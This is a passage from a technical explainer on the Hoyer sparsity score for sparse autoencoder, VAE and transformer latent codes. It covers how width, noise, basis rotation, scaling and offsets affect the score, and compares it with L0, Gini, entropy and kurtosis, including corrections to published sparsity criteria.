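The expected score needs a correction for short codes. The direction of a Gaussian vector is independent of its length, so the expected R is exactly the expected L1 divided by the expected L2. For 32 coordinates with standard deviation 1, this is 25.53/5.61, or 4.55, which gives an expected score of 0.24. At 768 coordinates the expected score is 0.21. Pure noise would therefore score slightly higher at 32 coordinates than at 768, the two sizes that Prokhorov and colleagues used. The scores of single codes also vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 at 32 coordinates, so an average over many codes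 is much more informative than one score.

### Faint noise

How far low-level noise pulls the score down also depends on width. With one coordinate of size 1 and all the others at 0.01, as in the earlier example, two widths give:

| Latents (d) | L1 | L2 | R² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.63 | 1.003 | 2.6 | 0.91 |
| 16,384 | 164.83 | 1.624 | about 10,300 | 0.21 |

At the larger width, the score is about the same as for random Gaussian coordinates. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) lists as an advantage of Hoyer's measure that adding a small amount to every entry does not change the score much. That is true only if the amount is small compared with 1/√d times the largest entry, where d is the number of entries. If one coordinate is large and the others are each 1/√d times its size, the combined L2 norm of the others is about equal to the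 large coordinate, and the score is only about 0.29 for large d. The ratio 1/√d is 0.125 for 64 latents but only 0.008 for 16,384.

*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) calls the L1/L2 ratio "overly sensitive" to this kind of noise and proposes ratios of norms with other powers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in the same way. With L2 and L4 (the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers), for example, the 16,384-latent code scores 0.94. But weaker latents then count for less even when they are meaningful. For two latents with activations of 2 and 1, the effective number is 1.8 with L1 and L2, and 1.5 with L2 and L4.

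For images, *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) uses a Hoyer-like index that replaces the L1 norm with the absolute value of the sum, so that positive and negative noise largely cancel. This would not suit VAE codes, because their meaningful values can have either sign and would cancel too. It would not help with ReLU codes, because all their noise is positive.

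Most SAE codes avoid the problem because their inactive latents are exactly zero. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that some architectures leave many latents at tiny non-zero values, which makes a simple count of non-zero latents misleading. It also reports how many latents, starting with the strongest, are needed to reach 75% and 95% of the total activation. This measure works if the tiny values add up to little. In the 16,384-latent example, they add up to so much that reaching 75% takes 12,264 latents.

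### Making scores comparable

The simplest improvement is to report R² and d along with the score. R² does not change when zeros or dead latents are added, so it distinguishes an SAE with 32 effectively active latents from one with 64 equally well at any width. It doubles when a code is duplicated, which is reasonable if a reader has to interpret every copy. Kuang and colleagues divide R² by d, which is useful for checking a distribution but makes the result depend on padding again. R² is just as vulnerable to faint noise as the Hoyer score.

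Dropping dead latents before computing the score removes the padding they cause, but the result depends on what counts as dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in 10 million tokens, while *Explanations that Transfer* counts it as dead if it never activates on the training documents or queries. A latent that activates once in 10 million tokens is nearly as useless to a reader as a dead one, but it can still count in full towards d. The correction matters most for SAEs trained without safeguards against dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in such SAEs, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, which had safeguards.

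Comparing codes only at equal width avoids most of these problems. It also controls for the effect that width itself can have on interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated interpretability score of 0.565 for the neurons of an ordinary dense model, 0.667 for a dense model widened to match the sparse one, and 0.866 for the sparse model. About a third of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore appeared without any added sparsity, although the confidence intervals of the two dense models just touch. Gao and colleagues likewise consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths, because more latents make a low error easier to reach. Equal width is not enough if one SAE has many more dead latents than the other, and requiring it rules out comparisons between most published results.

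Subtracting a chance baseline is most useful for VAEs and ordinary network activations, where a random code with the same d and the same activation function is a sensible baseline. The adjusted score still depends on width. With 32 equally active latents, subtracting the Gaussian baseline leaves about 0.57 at 512 latents and 0.78 at 65,536. For a TopK SAE, the appropriate baseline is an untrained SAE with the same settings. This baseline already scores close to the maximum, so the remaining difference is small and R² is easier to interpret.

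## How does the score depend on the basis and on the scale of each coordinate?

Two codes with the same number of latents and the same information can get opposite scores. The code (1, 0) scores 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0 because the rotation raises L1 from 1 to 1.41 and leaves L2 at 1. The rotation loses no information, since a decoder can rotate the code back and produce the same output. Smaller rotations also lower the score, to 0.80 after 5 degrees and 0.62 after 10.

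Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that L2 is the only norm built from powers of the entries that every rotation leaves unchanged. The Hoyer score compares L2 with L1, so it depends on the basis. Only rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs leave every vector's score unchanged. Any other rotation moves at least one axis vector off the axes, which lowers its score from 1.

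### Rotating a long code

After a random rotation, a code points in a uniformly random direction, as does a vector of independent Gaussian coordinates. Length does not affect the score, so the rotated code's expected score is the Gaussian baseline, about 0.20 for long codes, however sparse the code was before. For a code with 32 equally active latents out of 16,384, the rotation lowers the score from 0.963 to about 0.20 and raises the effective number of active latents from 32 to about 10,400.

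A rotation can also make a code sparser. Any single code can be rotated onto an axis, which raises its score to 1. But the same rotation applies to every code in the dataset, and it can raise all their scores to 1 only if each code lies along one of the same d perpendicular directions. The average score over many inputs is therefore informative about the basis, but the score of one code is not.

### When a basis is arbitrary

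A basis is arbitrary when the rest of the model can absorb a rotation without changing the function the model computes. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, a vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that layers read and write this vector only through matrices, which can include a rotation and its inverse. To test this, they rotated a model with 200 million parameters, after modifying its normalisation layers to treat all directions alike. Its test loss, about 3.02, barely changed.

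The rotation has to be the same throughout the network. *ARO* (2026) describes it as shared by the embeddings, all layers and the final output matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions two components that interfere with it: normalisation layers that multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and an output matrix that is frozen during training and so cannot adapt.

### The rotation theorem for β-VAEs

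The usual VAE has a similar freedom. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about the β-VAE, which multiplies the Kullback–Leibler penalty by a constant β. They assume a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and the same variance in every direction, and an encoder that outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix S. For any rotation R, they change the encoder's mean to Rμ and its covariance to RSRᵀ, and have the decoder undo the rotation first. The objective stays the same for two reasons:

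1. A draw from the new encoder is a rotated draw from the old one. The decoder rotates it back, so the expected reconstruction error does not change.
2. The prior's density depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the encoder's distribution therefore leaves its divergence from the prior unchanged.

For example, suppose μ = (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both latents and a standard normal prior. The penalty is ½ × 2² = 2. After a 45-degree rotation, μ is (1.41, 1.41) and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The objective does not change, but the Hoyer score of the mean falls from 1 to 0.

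The theorem requires an encoder whose covariance can rotate too. Most VAEs output one standard deviation per latent, which makes the covariance matrix diagonal, and a rotated diagonal matrix is usually not diagonal. Suppose the decoder's output depends on precise values along one direction, where the noise variance is 0.01, and doesn't depend on the perpendicular direction, where the variance is 1. If the latents line up with these directions, the variances add ½(0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01), or 1.81, to the penalty. If the latents lie at 45 degrees to them, a diagonal encoder that keeps the noise equally low in the important direction adds at least 3.62, which it achieves by giving both latents a variance of 0.01. Training therefore favours the aligned basis.

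This preference depends on how much precision each direction needs, not on whether a person could name that direction. If two directions need the same precision, their variances are equal and rotating them carries no penalty. Mathieu and colleagues accept that β can affect disentanglement indirectly through the diagonal covariance, but in their experiments on images of simple shapes, raising β with an equal-variance prior did not improve it.

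Gaussian priors with a different variance for each latent improved disentanglement at a given reconstruction error. Independent Student-t priors, which have heavier tails, also improved it, but made reconstruction slightly worse. The results varied greatly between training runs. Under a Student-t prior, (2, 0) is more probable than (1.41, 1.41), so the prior favours codes near the axes. The sparse prior in the Fashion-MNIST experiment breaks the symmetry in a similar way.

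### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged when something in the model or its training treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Neurons have a privileged basis because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the order of the two operations matters, later layers cannot recover the original output simply by undoing the rotation. Singh proves, in the context of optimisers, that a function applied to each entry separately commutes with all rotations only if it is linear.

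The Hoyer score of neuron activations is therefore less arbitrary than that of a residual stream, but it still does not show that each neuron has one meaning. According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, activation functions encourage a network to give each feature its own neuron, but this is impossible when important features outnumber neurons. The latents of a ReLU SAE also have a privileged basis, and an L1 penalty reinforces it because L1 also depends on the basis.

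In practice, residual streams have a preferred basis, although in theory they should not. In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached absolute values above 6. They also used a more general test that needs no threshold, kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Gaussian values have a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3.

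Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation layers and rounding errors as the main cause. They suspected Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam depends on the basis because it scales each parameter's update using a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. Caples and Neuhaus tested this on a model with 12 million parameters in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Kurtosis minus 3 rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly along the gradient.

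Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimisers on models with 130 million parameters. They also tried OrthoAdam, their own version of Adam, which rotates the gradients before computing the running estimates. All the models in this table use a modified attention function that allows a head to attend to nothing:

| Optimiser | Gains in normalisation layers | Kurtosis |
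|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per layer | 140 |
| RMSProp | One per layer | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | One per layer | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | One per layer | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One per layer | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 |

Kurtosis was also high, at 323, with OrthoAdam and the ordinary attention function (last row), so Adam is not the only possible cause. In the longer training runs with this setting, the remaining outliers were mainly at the first token of the text.

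Such outliers can raise the Hoyer score. If 1,280 coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the score is about 0.21, and setting one coordinate to 50 raises it to about 0.53. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers for every input in the models they examined, and they suspect that these coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with outlier coordinates, so the question is open. Either way, a coordinate that is large for every input raises the score without distinguishing one input from another.

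McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. This cannot be exactly true of two models that both have outliers, because a uniform rotation would spread one model's outliers across all the coordinates of the other. But if the finding holds for most directions, comparing the models coordinate by coordinate makes little sense.

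Adam matters for the β-VAE theorem too, because the theorem covers only the objective, not the path training takes. Singh shows the difference in attention heads, where query and key vectors can rotate together without changing the model's output. Two rotated copies of a model stay equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverge at the first step, and the products of their query and key weights end up 56% apart. Mathieu and colleagues also trained their VAEs with Adam, so the basis may have influenced their latents even where the objective did not depend on it.

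### Latents on different scales

Multiplying a whole code by ten leaves its score unchanged, but multiplying only one latent by ten changes it. The code (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.72. Suppose the first latent has a standard deviation of 10 across the dataset and the others have a standard deviation of 1. The high score then comes only from the first latent's larger scale, because dividing each latent by its standard deviation gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 0.

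Mathieu and colleagues divide each latent by its standard deviation over the dataset, compute the Hoyer score of each code, and average the scores over inputs. They want a high score to mean that different inputs activate different latents. Without the division, a VAE could score high because a few latents vary much more than the rest, which β-VAEs encourage by leaving some latents unused.

Dividing each latent by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale, but in codes with many zeros it gives rarely active latents much more weight. If a latent has the value a on a fraction p of inputs and is zero on the rest, its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). After the division, its active value is 1/√(p(1 − p)), whatever a was. This is 2 for a latent active on half of the inputs and about 100 for one active on one input in 10,000. If these are the only active latents in a code of four, the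 normalised code is (0, 0, 2, 100), which scores 0.98, whereas two equal activations would score 0.59. The division is also undefined for a latent that is never active.

Nearly constant latents are a bigger problem. Mathieu and colleagues' formula divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Suppose one latent stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the other three latents have a standard deviation of 1. The code (0.5, 1, 1, 1) becomes (50, 1, 1, 1), and its score rises from 0.06 to 0.94. The latent that varies least dominates every code. Subtracting the mean first prevents this, but the division still enlarges tiny variations to the same size as real ones. It is safer to exclude latents whose standard deviation is below a stated threshold and to report how many were excluded.

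### Encoder means and sampled codes

For a VAE, the score also depends on whether one uses the encoder's means or samples from its distribution. The means of an unused latent barely vary across the dataset, but its samples vary as much as samples from the prior.

Consider a VAE with 16 latents, 8 of them unused. Suppose the means of the used latents are Gaussian across the dataset with standard deviation 1 and have little encoder noise, and the means of the unused latents vary by only about 0.001, also as Gaussians around 0. The expected scores are:

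| Code | Each latent divided by | Contribution of an unused latent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Nothing | Almost zero | 0.56 |
| Means | Standard deviation of the means | Tiny variations, enlarged to full size | 0.25 |
| Means | Standard deviation of the samples | Almost zero | 0.56 |
| Samples | Standard deviation of the samples | Random noise | 0.25 |

The same model scores either 0.56 or 0.25 depending on the method, and 16 random Gaussian coordinates would also score 0.25. Prokhorov and colleagues use the method in the last row. They draw one code per input, divide by the standard deviation, and average the scores. They also plot scores for the means. Mathieu and colleagues' description fits more than one row, because they mention the mean encoding of each input but scale each latent by its "aggregate distribution", which normally includes the encoder noise. Their scores are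 therefore hard to compare with those of Prokhorov and colleagues, even though both papers give the same formula.

### Constant offsets

Adding a constant to a latent changes the score, even though a decoder can subtract the constant. For example, adding 5 to each coordinate of (0, 0, 0, 3) lowers the score from 1 to 0.05. For residual-stream activations, where zero has no special meaning, subtracting each coordinate's mean over the dataset removes such offsets. Some bilinear autoencoders learn an offset instead.

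In a ReLU code, zero means that the latent is inactive, and subtracting the mean destroys this information. Suppose each of 16,384 latents is active with value 1 on the same small share of inputs, and 32 are active at a time. Subtracting the means gives every inactive latent a small negative value. Together, these values double L1 but hardly change L2. The effective number of active latents rises from 32 to about 128, and the score drops from 0.963 to 0.919.

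It is better to remove the offset from the SAE's input. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard a design in which the SAE subtracts a learned vector from the activations before encoding them and adds it back after decoding. The latents then don't need to represent the constant part of the activations.

### SAE latents and decoder weights

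In an SAE, each latent multiplies a direction stored in the decoder. The code (0, 0, 2, 2) scores 0.59, and in this example the decoder directions of its two active latents have equal length. Multiplying the last latent by 10 and dividing its decoder direction by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the code becomes (0, 0, 2, 20), which scores 0.91.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, like Hoyer in sparse coding, fix the length of every decoder direction at 1 so that the model can't lower its L1 penalty by rescaling its latents. A Hoyer penalty needs the same constraint, because without it a model could lower the penalty by enlarging some latents and shrinking others.

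When an SAE's decoder directions have length 1, each latent's value equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. For other SAEs, multiplying each latent by the length of its decoder direction before scoring has the same effect. This scaling is usually better for SAEs than dividing each latent by its standard deviation, which gives rare latents extra weight.

### What a paper needs to state

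To make a Hoyer score reproducible, a paper needs to state the following along with the formula:

- **Vector:** the layer, and whether the values come from before or after the activation function. For a VAE, this includes whether the codes are means or samples, and how many draws there are per input.
- **Basis:** whether the coordinates are the model's own or the result of a rotation, for example onto principal components.
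- **Offset and scale:** what was subtracted from each latent and what it was divided or multiplied by. If these are dataset statistics, the paper should say which data they come from and whether they describe means or samples.
- **Exclusions:** the number of latents that count towards d, the threshold for leaving out dead or nearly constant ones, and the treatment of all-zero codes.
- **Averaging:** whether the reported number is an average over the scores of inputs or over the scores of latents.

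## How does the Hoyer score compare with other sparsity measures?

Two researchers can agree on the vector, the basis and the scale and still disagree about which of two codes is sparser, because they use different formulas. This table applies nine measures to four codes of the same length:

| Measure | Sparser when | [0, 0, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 1, 1, 8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
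| L0 | lower | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Thresholded L0 (above 1.5) | lower | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | lower | 2 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Hoyer score | higher | 0.586 | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.656 |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | lower | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.451 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.361 | 0.477 |
| Entropy | lower | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Kurtosis, uncentred | higher | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.420 | 0.913 |
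| Excess kurtosis | higher | −2.00 | −1.43 | −1.15 | −0.67 |

The Hoyer score ranks [1, 1, 1, 8] as the sparsest of the four codes because one latent dominates it. The Gini index and entropy rank [0, 0, 1, 1] as the sparsest because half of its latents are zero. Excess kurtosis ranks [0, 0, 1, 1] as the least sparse.

### Counts and sums

L0 ranks [1, 1, 1, 8] last because all four of its latents are non-zero. Thresholded L0 counts only the magnitudes above a chosen threshold, here 1.5, so it ignores faint noise. But the threshold is in the units of the code, so rescaling a code can change its count. With the same threshold, [0, 0, 1, 1] has no active latents, while [0, 0, 10, 10] has two. Hurley and Rickard consider this dependence on the threshold undesirable. It is less of a problem when the unit of measurement has a natural meaning. For example, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing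 Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a unit as active if it fires more than four spikes in response to an image, and reports the fraction of inactive units.

L1 also depends on units, and it gives [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] the same value. Its advantage over L0 is that it has a useful gradient for training. L0 doesn't, because a small change to a non-zero latent leaves it the same.

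### Treves–Rolls sparseness

Neuroscientists often use a measure by Treves and Rolls, which divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses. For a non-negative code,

a = (L1/d)² / (L2²/d) = R²/d.

This is the effective number of active latents as a fraction of all latents. At a fixed d, a rises exactly when the Hoyer score falls, so the two measures rank non-negative codes in opposite order, as in the table. Their scales differ. With 25 equally active latents out of 100, a is 0.25 and the Hoyer score is 0.56. The Vinje–Gallant formula reverses a and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

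*The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* calls *a* the activity fraction. For on-off neurons, *a* is exactly the fraction that are active. The paper lists among the measure's advantages that it also works for graded responses and assumes nothing about the shape, mean or variance of their distribution. The minimum of *a* is 1/d, when a single neuron is active, not 0 as the paper states.

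The usual formula adds up the responses without taking absolute values. This doesn't matter for firing rates, but it does for VAE codes, where (1, −1) would get 0 instead of 1. *Creative destruction*, which simulates activity on a mammal's brain network, gives 0.64 for a standard normal distribution. This is 2/π, the value for the magnitudes of normal draws. The signed draws would cancel and give about 0.

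### The Gini index and entropy

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the magnitudes sorted from smallest to largest as z₍₁₎, …, z₍d₎, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ (z₍ₖ₎/L1) · (d − k + ½)/d, summed over k from 1 to d.

The Gini index depends on each coordinate's size through its share of L1, and on its rank k through the weight (d − k + ½)/d. If an amount moves from one coordinate to a smaller one without changing the order, the Gini index falls in proportion to the number of ranks between them, whereas the change in the Hoyer score depends on the difference between their sizes. The Hoyer score is therefore more sensitive to changes among the few largest latents.

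When k of d latents are equally active and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/d. With 16,384 latents, it is 0.998 for 32 active latents and 0.996 for 64. These values are even closer together than the corresponding Hoyer scores, 0.963 and 0.945. Faint noise also lowers the Gini index more than the Hoyer score. For a code with one coordinate of size 1 and 16,383 of size 0.01, the Hoyer score is 0.21 and the Gini index is 0.006.

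The entropy of a latent code is S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |zᵢ|/L1 is each latent's share of L1. S is 0 when only one latent is active and ln k when k latents are active with equal magnitude, so e^S is another effective number of active latents. For [0, 1, 3, 5], e^S is 2.55, between the L0 of 3 and the R² of 2.31. Some authors use shares of L2² instead, which gives large latents more weight.

### Two kinds of kurtosis

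Hurley and Rickard define kurtosis as Σzᵢ⁴/(Σzᵢ²)², which equals 1/k when k latents share the same nonzero value and the rest are zero. Neuroscience papers such as *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* usually compute excess kurtosis. This is the mean-centred kurtosis that Elhage and colleagues applied to residual streams, with 3 subtracted so that a normal distribution gets 0.

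Subtracting the mean greatly changes the result for codes with many active latents. In [0, 0, 1, 1], every coordinate is 0.5 away from the mean, which gives the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2. Moving one unit from the 5 to the 1 in [0, 1, 3, 5] makes the code more equal but raises its excess kurtosis from −1.43 to −1.15. Excess kurtosis is a more sensible measure when few latents are active. If a fraction p of latents are equally active and the rest are zero, it equals 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is about 507 for 32 active latents out of 16,384 and about 251 for 64, so excess kurtosis separates these codes far more clearly than the Gini index or the Hoyer score.

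Like the Hoyer score, kurtosis across neurons depends on each neuron's scale. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* therefore also computes kurtosis after dividing each neuron's responses by their mean over all images.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Hurley and Rickard compare fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them from the economics of inequality. They describe the coordinates as people's wealth, and higher values always mean sparser:

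- Robin Hood: moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one, without making the poorer one richer than the other, lowers the measure.
- Scaling: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same positive factor changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: giving everyone the same extra amount lowers the measure, unless all were equal to begin with.
- Cloning: adding an identical copy of the population changes nothing.
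- Bill Gates: once any one person is rich enough, making that person richer raises the measure.
- Babies: adding a person with no wealth raises the measure.

"Comparing Measures of Sparsity" finds that only the Gini index meets all six criteria, while the Hoyer score fails only Cloning. The paper calls Cloning "somewhat controversial" and notes that both measures meet every criterion when the number of coordinates is fixed.

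One entry in their table cannot be right. L2/L1 fails Rising Tide while the Hoyer score passes it. L2/L1 is 1/R, so at a fixed length it rises exactly when the Hoyer score does, and Rising Tide only compares codes of the same length. Their own test pair confirms that both measures pass:

| Measure | [1, 3, 5] | [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] |
|---|---|---|
| L2/L1 | 0.657 | 0.637 |
| Hoyer score | 0.288 | 0.222 |

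The mistake is in the algebra of their proof. Adding a positive constant c to every magnitude lowers L2/L1 exactly when

(d · L2² − L1²)(2 · L1 + d · c) > 0.

The first factor is positive unless all magnitudes are equal, by the same inequality that gives R its upper bound of √d. Hurley and Rickard multiply L1² by d instead of multiplying L2² by d, which makes an expression negative that should be positive. Their list of examples also reverses the desired outcome for this pair, with [1, 3, 5] scoring lower.

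The 2009 journal version of Hurley and Rickard's paper reports that two measures, the Gini index and the pq-mean with p ≤ 1 and q > 1, pass all six criteria. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) writes the pq-mean as the negative ratio of two power means. With p = 1 and q = 2, it equals −R/√d, which ranks codes of a fixed length in the same order as L2/L1. The journal result therefore implies that L2/L1 passes Rising Tide.

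### Which criteria matter for latent codes

Only three of the six criteria are independent. Hurley and Rickard prove that Bill Gates follows from Robin Hood and Scaling, and that Babies follows if Cloning holds too. Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling, because adding a constant to every coordinate and then rescaling to the original total moves the coordinates towards their mean. For example, adding 0.5 to each coordinate of [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5]. Multiplying by 6/7 to restore the total of 9 then gives about [1.29, 3, 4.71], which is also the result of transferring about 0.29 from the largest coordinate of [1, 3, 5] to the smallest.

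This makes it fairly easy to construct measures that pass all six criteria. One is 1 − R/√d, a version of Diao and colleagues' PQ Index. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) credits them with proving that the PQ Index passes every criterion. Another is 1 − R²/d, the reverse of Treves–Rolls sparseness. It ranks codes in the same order as 1 − R/√d, so it also passes all six.

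Negative entropy, ln d − S, is another example. Cao and colleagues list it as passing Bill Gates in their text but as failing in their table. They prove that it passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, so by Hurley and Rickard's theorems it also passes both Bill Gates and Babies. Hurley and Rickard's two measures based on Shannon entropy fail every test, but at least one of them fails Robin Hood only because it is printed with a sign that gives higher scores to more equal codes.

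With the Rising Tide entry corrected, the main measures compare as follows:

| Measure, signed so that sparser is higher | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of values up to a threshold | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| −L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
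| Kurtosis, uncentred | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer score | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, with one exception |
| Gini index, −R/√d, ln d − S | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Adding zeros to a code raises its Hoyer score unless the code has a single active latent, in which case the score is already 1. Any measure that gives all single-latent codes the same maximum score has this exception. The Gini index avoids it because its maximum for d latents is 1 − 1/d, which rises with d and is 0.75 for four latents.

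Whether Cloning is desirable depends on what the vector represents. Duplicating [0, 1] gives [0, 0, 1, 1], and the Gini index is 0.5 for both. If these are single codes, the first has one active latent to interpret and the second has two, so the Hoyer scores of 1 and 0.59 make more sense. For lifetime sparsity, the coordinates are inputs, and duplicating a representative sample should not change the result. Babies is also a doubtful requirement for single codes, because adding unused latents doesn't make a code easier to read. L0 satisfies Babies only because Hurley and Rickard count zeros, whereas SAE papers report the number of non-zero latents, which stays the same when unused latents are added.

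Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion more subtly. Changing [0.3, 1, 2] to [0.31, 0.99, 2] makes the two smaller values more equal, which should lower the score, but uncentred kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. This measure divides the sum of fourth powers by the square of the sum of squares, and the transfer reduces the denominator proportionally more than the numerator.

Hurley and Rickard also ran two numerical experiments. In the first, they drew more and more values from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, and only kurtosis, the Hoyer score and the Gini index levelled off. In the second, they increased the probability that each value was 0 instead of 1. Kurtosis barely changed until the vectors were almost completely sparse, then rose steeply, because it equals 1/k when k coordinates are active. With 100 coordinates, it is 0.02 when 50 are active and only 0.1 when 10 are. Hurley and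 Rickard consider this a problem when kurtosis is used as a training objective.

### Why SAE papers usually report L0

SAEs avoid L0's main weakness, its sensitivity to tiny values, because a ReLU or TopK activation function sets inactive latents to exactly zero. L0 is then easy to interpret as the number of active latents. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, describes one group of SAEs as having an L0 of about 50. They were trained with a sparsity coefficient of 0.0006, which does not by itself show how many latents are active. Unlike the Hoyer score, L0 also means the same thing at any SAE width.

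L0 is also convenient for designing experiments. Gao and colleagues use TopK partly because it lets them set L0 directly, as k, instead of tuning an L1 penalty. They fit a formula that predicts reconstruction error from the number of latents and k. To compare TopK with other activation functions at an L0 of 128, they had to interpolate the other functions' results because they could not set L0 precisely for those functions.

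L0 ignores how strongly the latents are active. A code with 32 latents at 1 has an L0 of 32 and an R² of 32. If one latent is at 10 and the other 31 are at 0.1, L0 is still 32, but R² is 1.7. Weak activations can matter for interpretation. Gao and colleagues described latents by the token patterns that activate them, and compared TopK and ReLU SAEs with the same number of latents and similar L0. The descriptions captured a share of the latents' activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations.

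The SAE with the higher Hoyer score would not necessarily have been the better one here, because at a fixed L0 the score rises when a few activations are strong and many are weak. Reporting L0 and R² together shows how many latents are active and how unevenly activation is distributed among them.

### Where researchers use Gini and kurtosis

*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses the Gini index to measure the sparsity of reinforcement-learning agents' representations. With the paper's method, agents with higher Gini values earned higher returns. The paper also states that high values often improve interpretability, but it reports a relationship with returns, not with interpretability.

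*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Gini index to measure how unevenly an SAE uses its latents overall, so a high value is a bad sign. At an L0 of about 128, the top 10% of latents in a TopK SAE accounted for about 86% of the activation, and the Gini index was 0.903. The paper's AEN-SAE design lowered the index to 0.670 and left about 3% of latents dead, but reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately. The two papers are consistent, because an SAE can activate few latents for each input and still use all its latents about equally often across the dataset.

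*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies the Gini index and entropy to another vector, the scores that link one latent to the tokens in a model's vocabulary. It treats concentrated scores as a sign that the latent has a clearer meaning. The entropy is calculated with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores before turning them into shares, so doubling all the scores changes the entropy but not the Gini index.

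Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing such a measure against interpretability. They correlated the automated interpretability scores of SAE latents with four statistics of each latent's activations over the data. Their table gives correlations of 0.20 for skew, 0.15 for kurtosis, 0.02 for variance and −0.09 for the mean, but their text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis. Either way, the relationship is weak, and it concerns lifetime sparsity, not the sparsity of single codes. They expected a relationship because interference from many other features should add up to something roughly normal, so a real feature should stand out by its heavier tails.

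*Inhibition benefits neural system identification* computes kurtosis, the Gini index and the Hoyer score for the weights of a network's first layer and for its activations. For the activations, it measures both lifetime and population sparsity. Reporting several measures is useful because agreement between them shows that a result does not depend on how one formula weights large and small values.

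### Other pairs of norms

*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* keeps the form of Hoyer's measure but replaces its two norms. Factor analysis describes many observed variables, such as scores on 24 mental tests, using a few underlying factors. A loading measures how strongly one variable relates to one factor, and analysts find a factor easy to name when only a few of its loadings are large. The paper scores each factor's loadings, which correspond to the basis images in Hoyer's experiments, not to latent codes.

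The paper shows how far small loadings can pull the Hoyer score down with a vector that has 95% of its mass in one entry but scores only about 0.7. That is right if "mass" means the sum of squares. With ten entries and the remaining 5% spread evenly over nine of them, the score is 0.70. If "mass" means the sum of magnitudes, a vector with the same split scores 0.98, so the example no longer shows small loadings lowering the score much.

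The general formula, for norms with powers p and q where 1 ≤ p < q, is

gs = (d^(1/p − 1/q) − ‖z‖ₚ/‖z‖_q) / (d^(1/p − 1/q) − 1).

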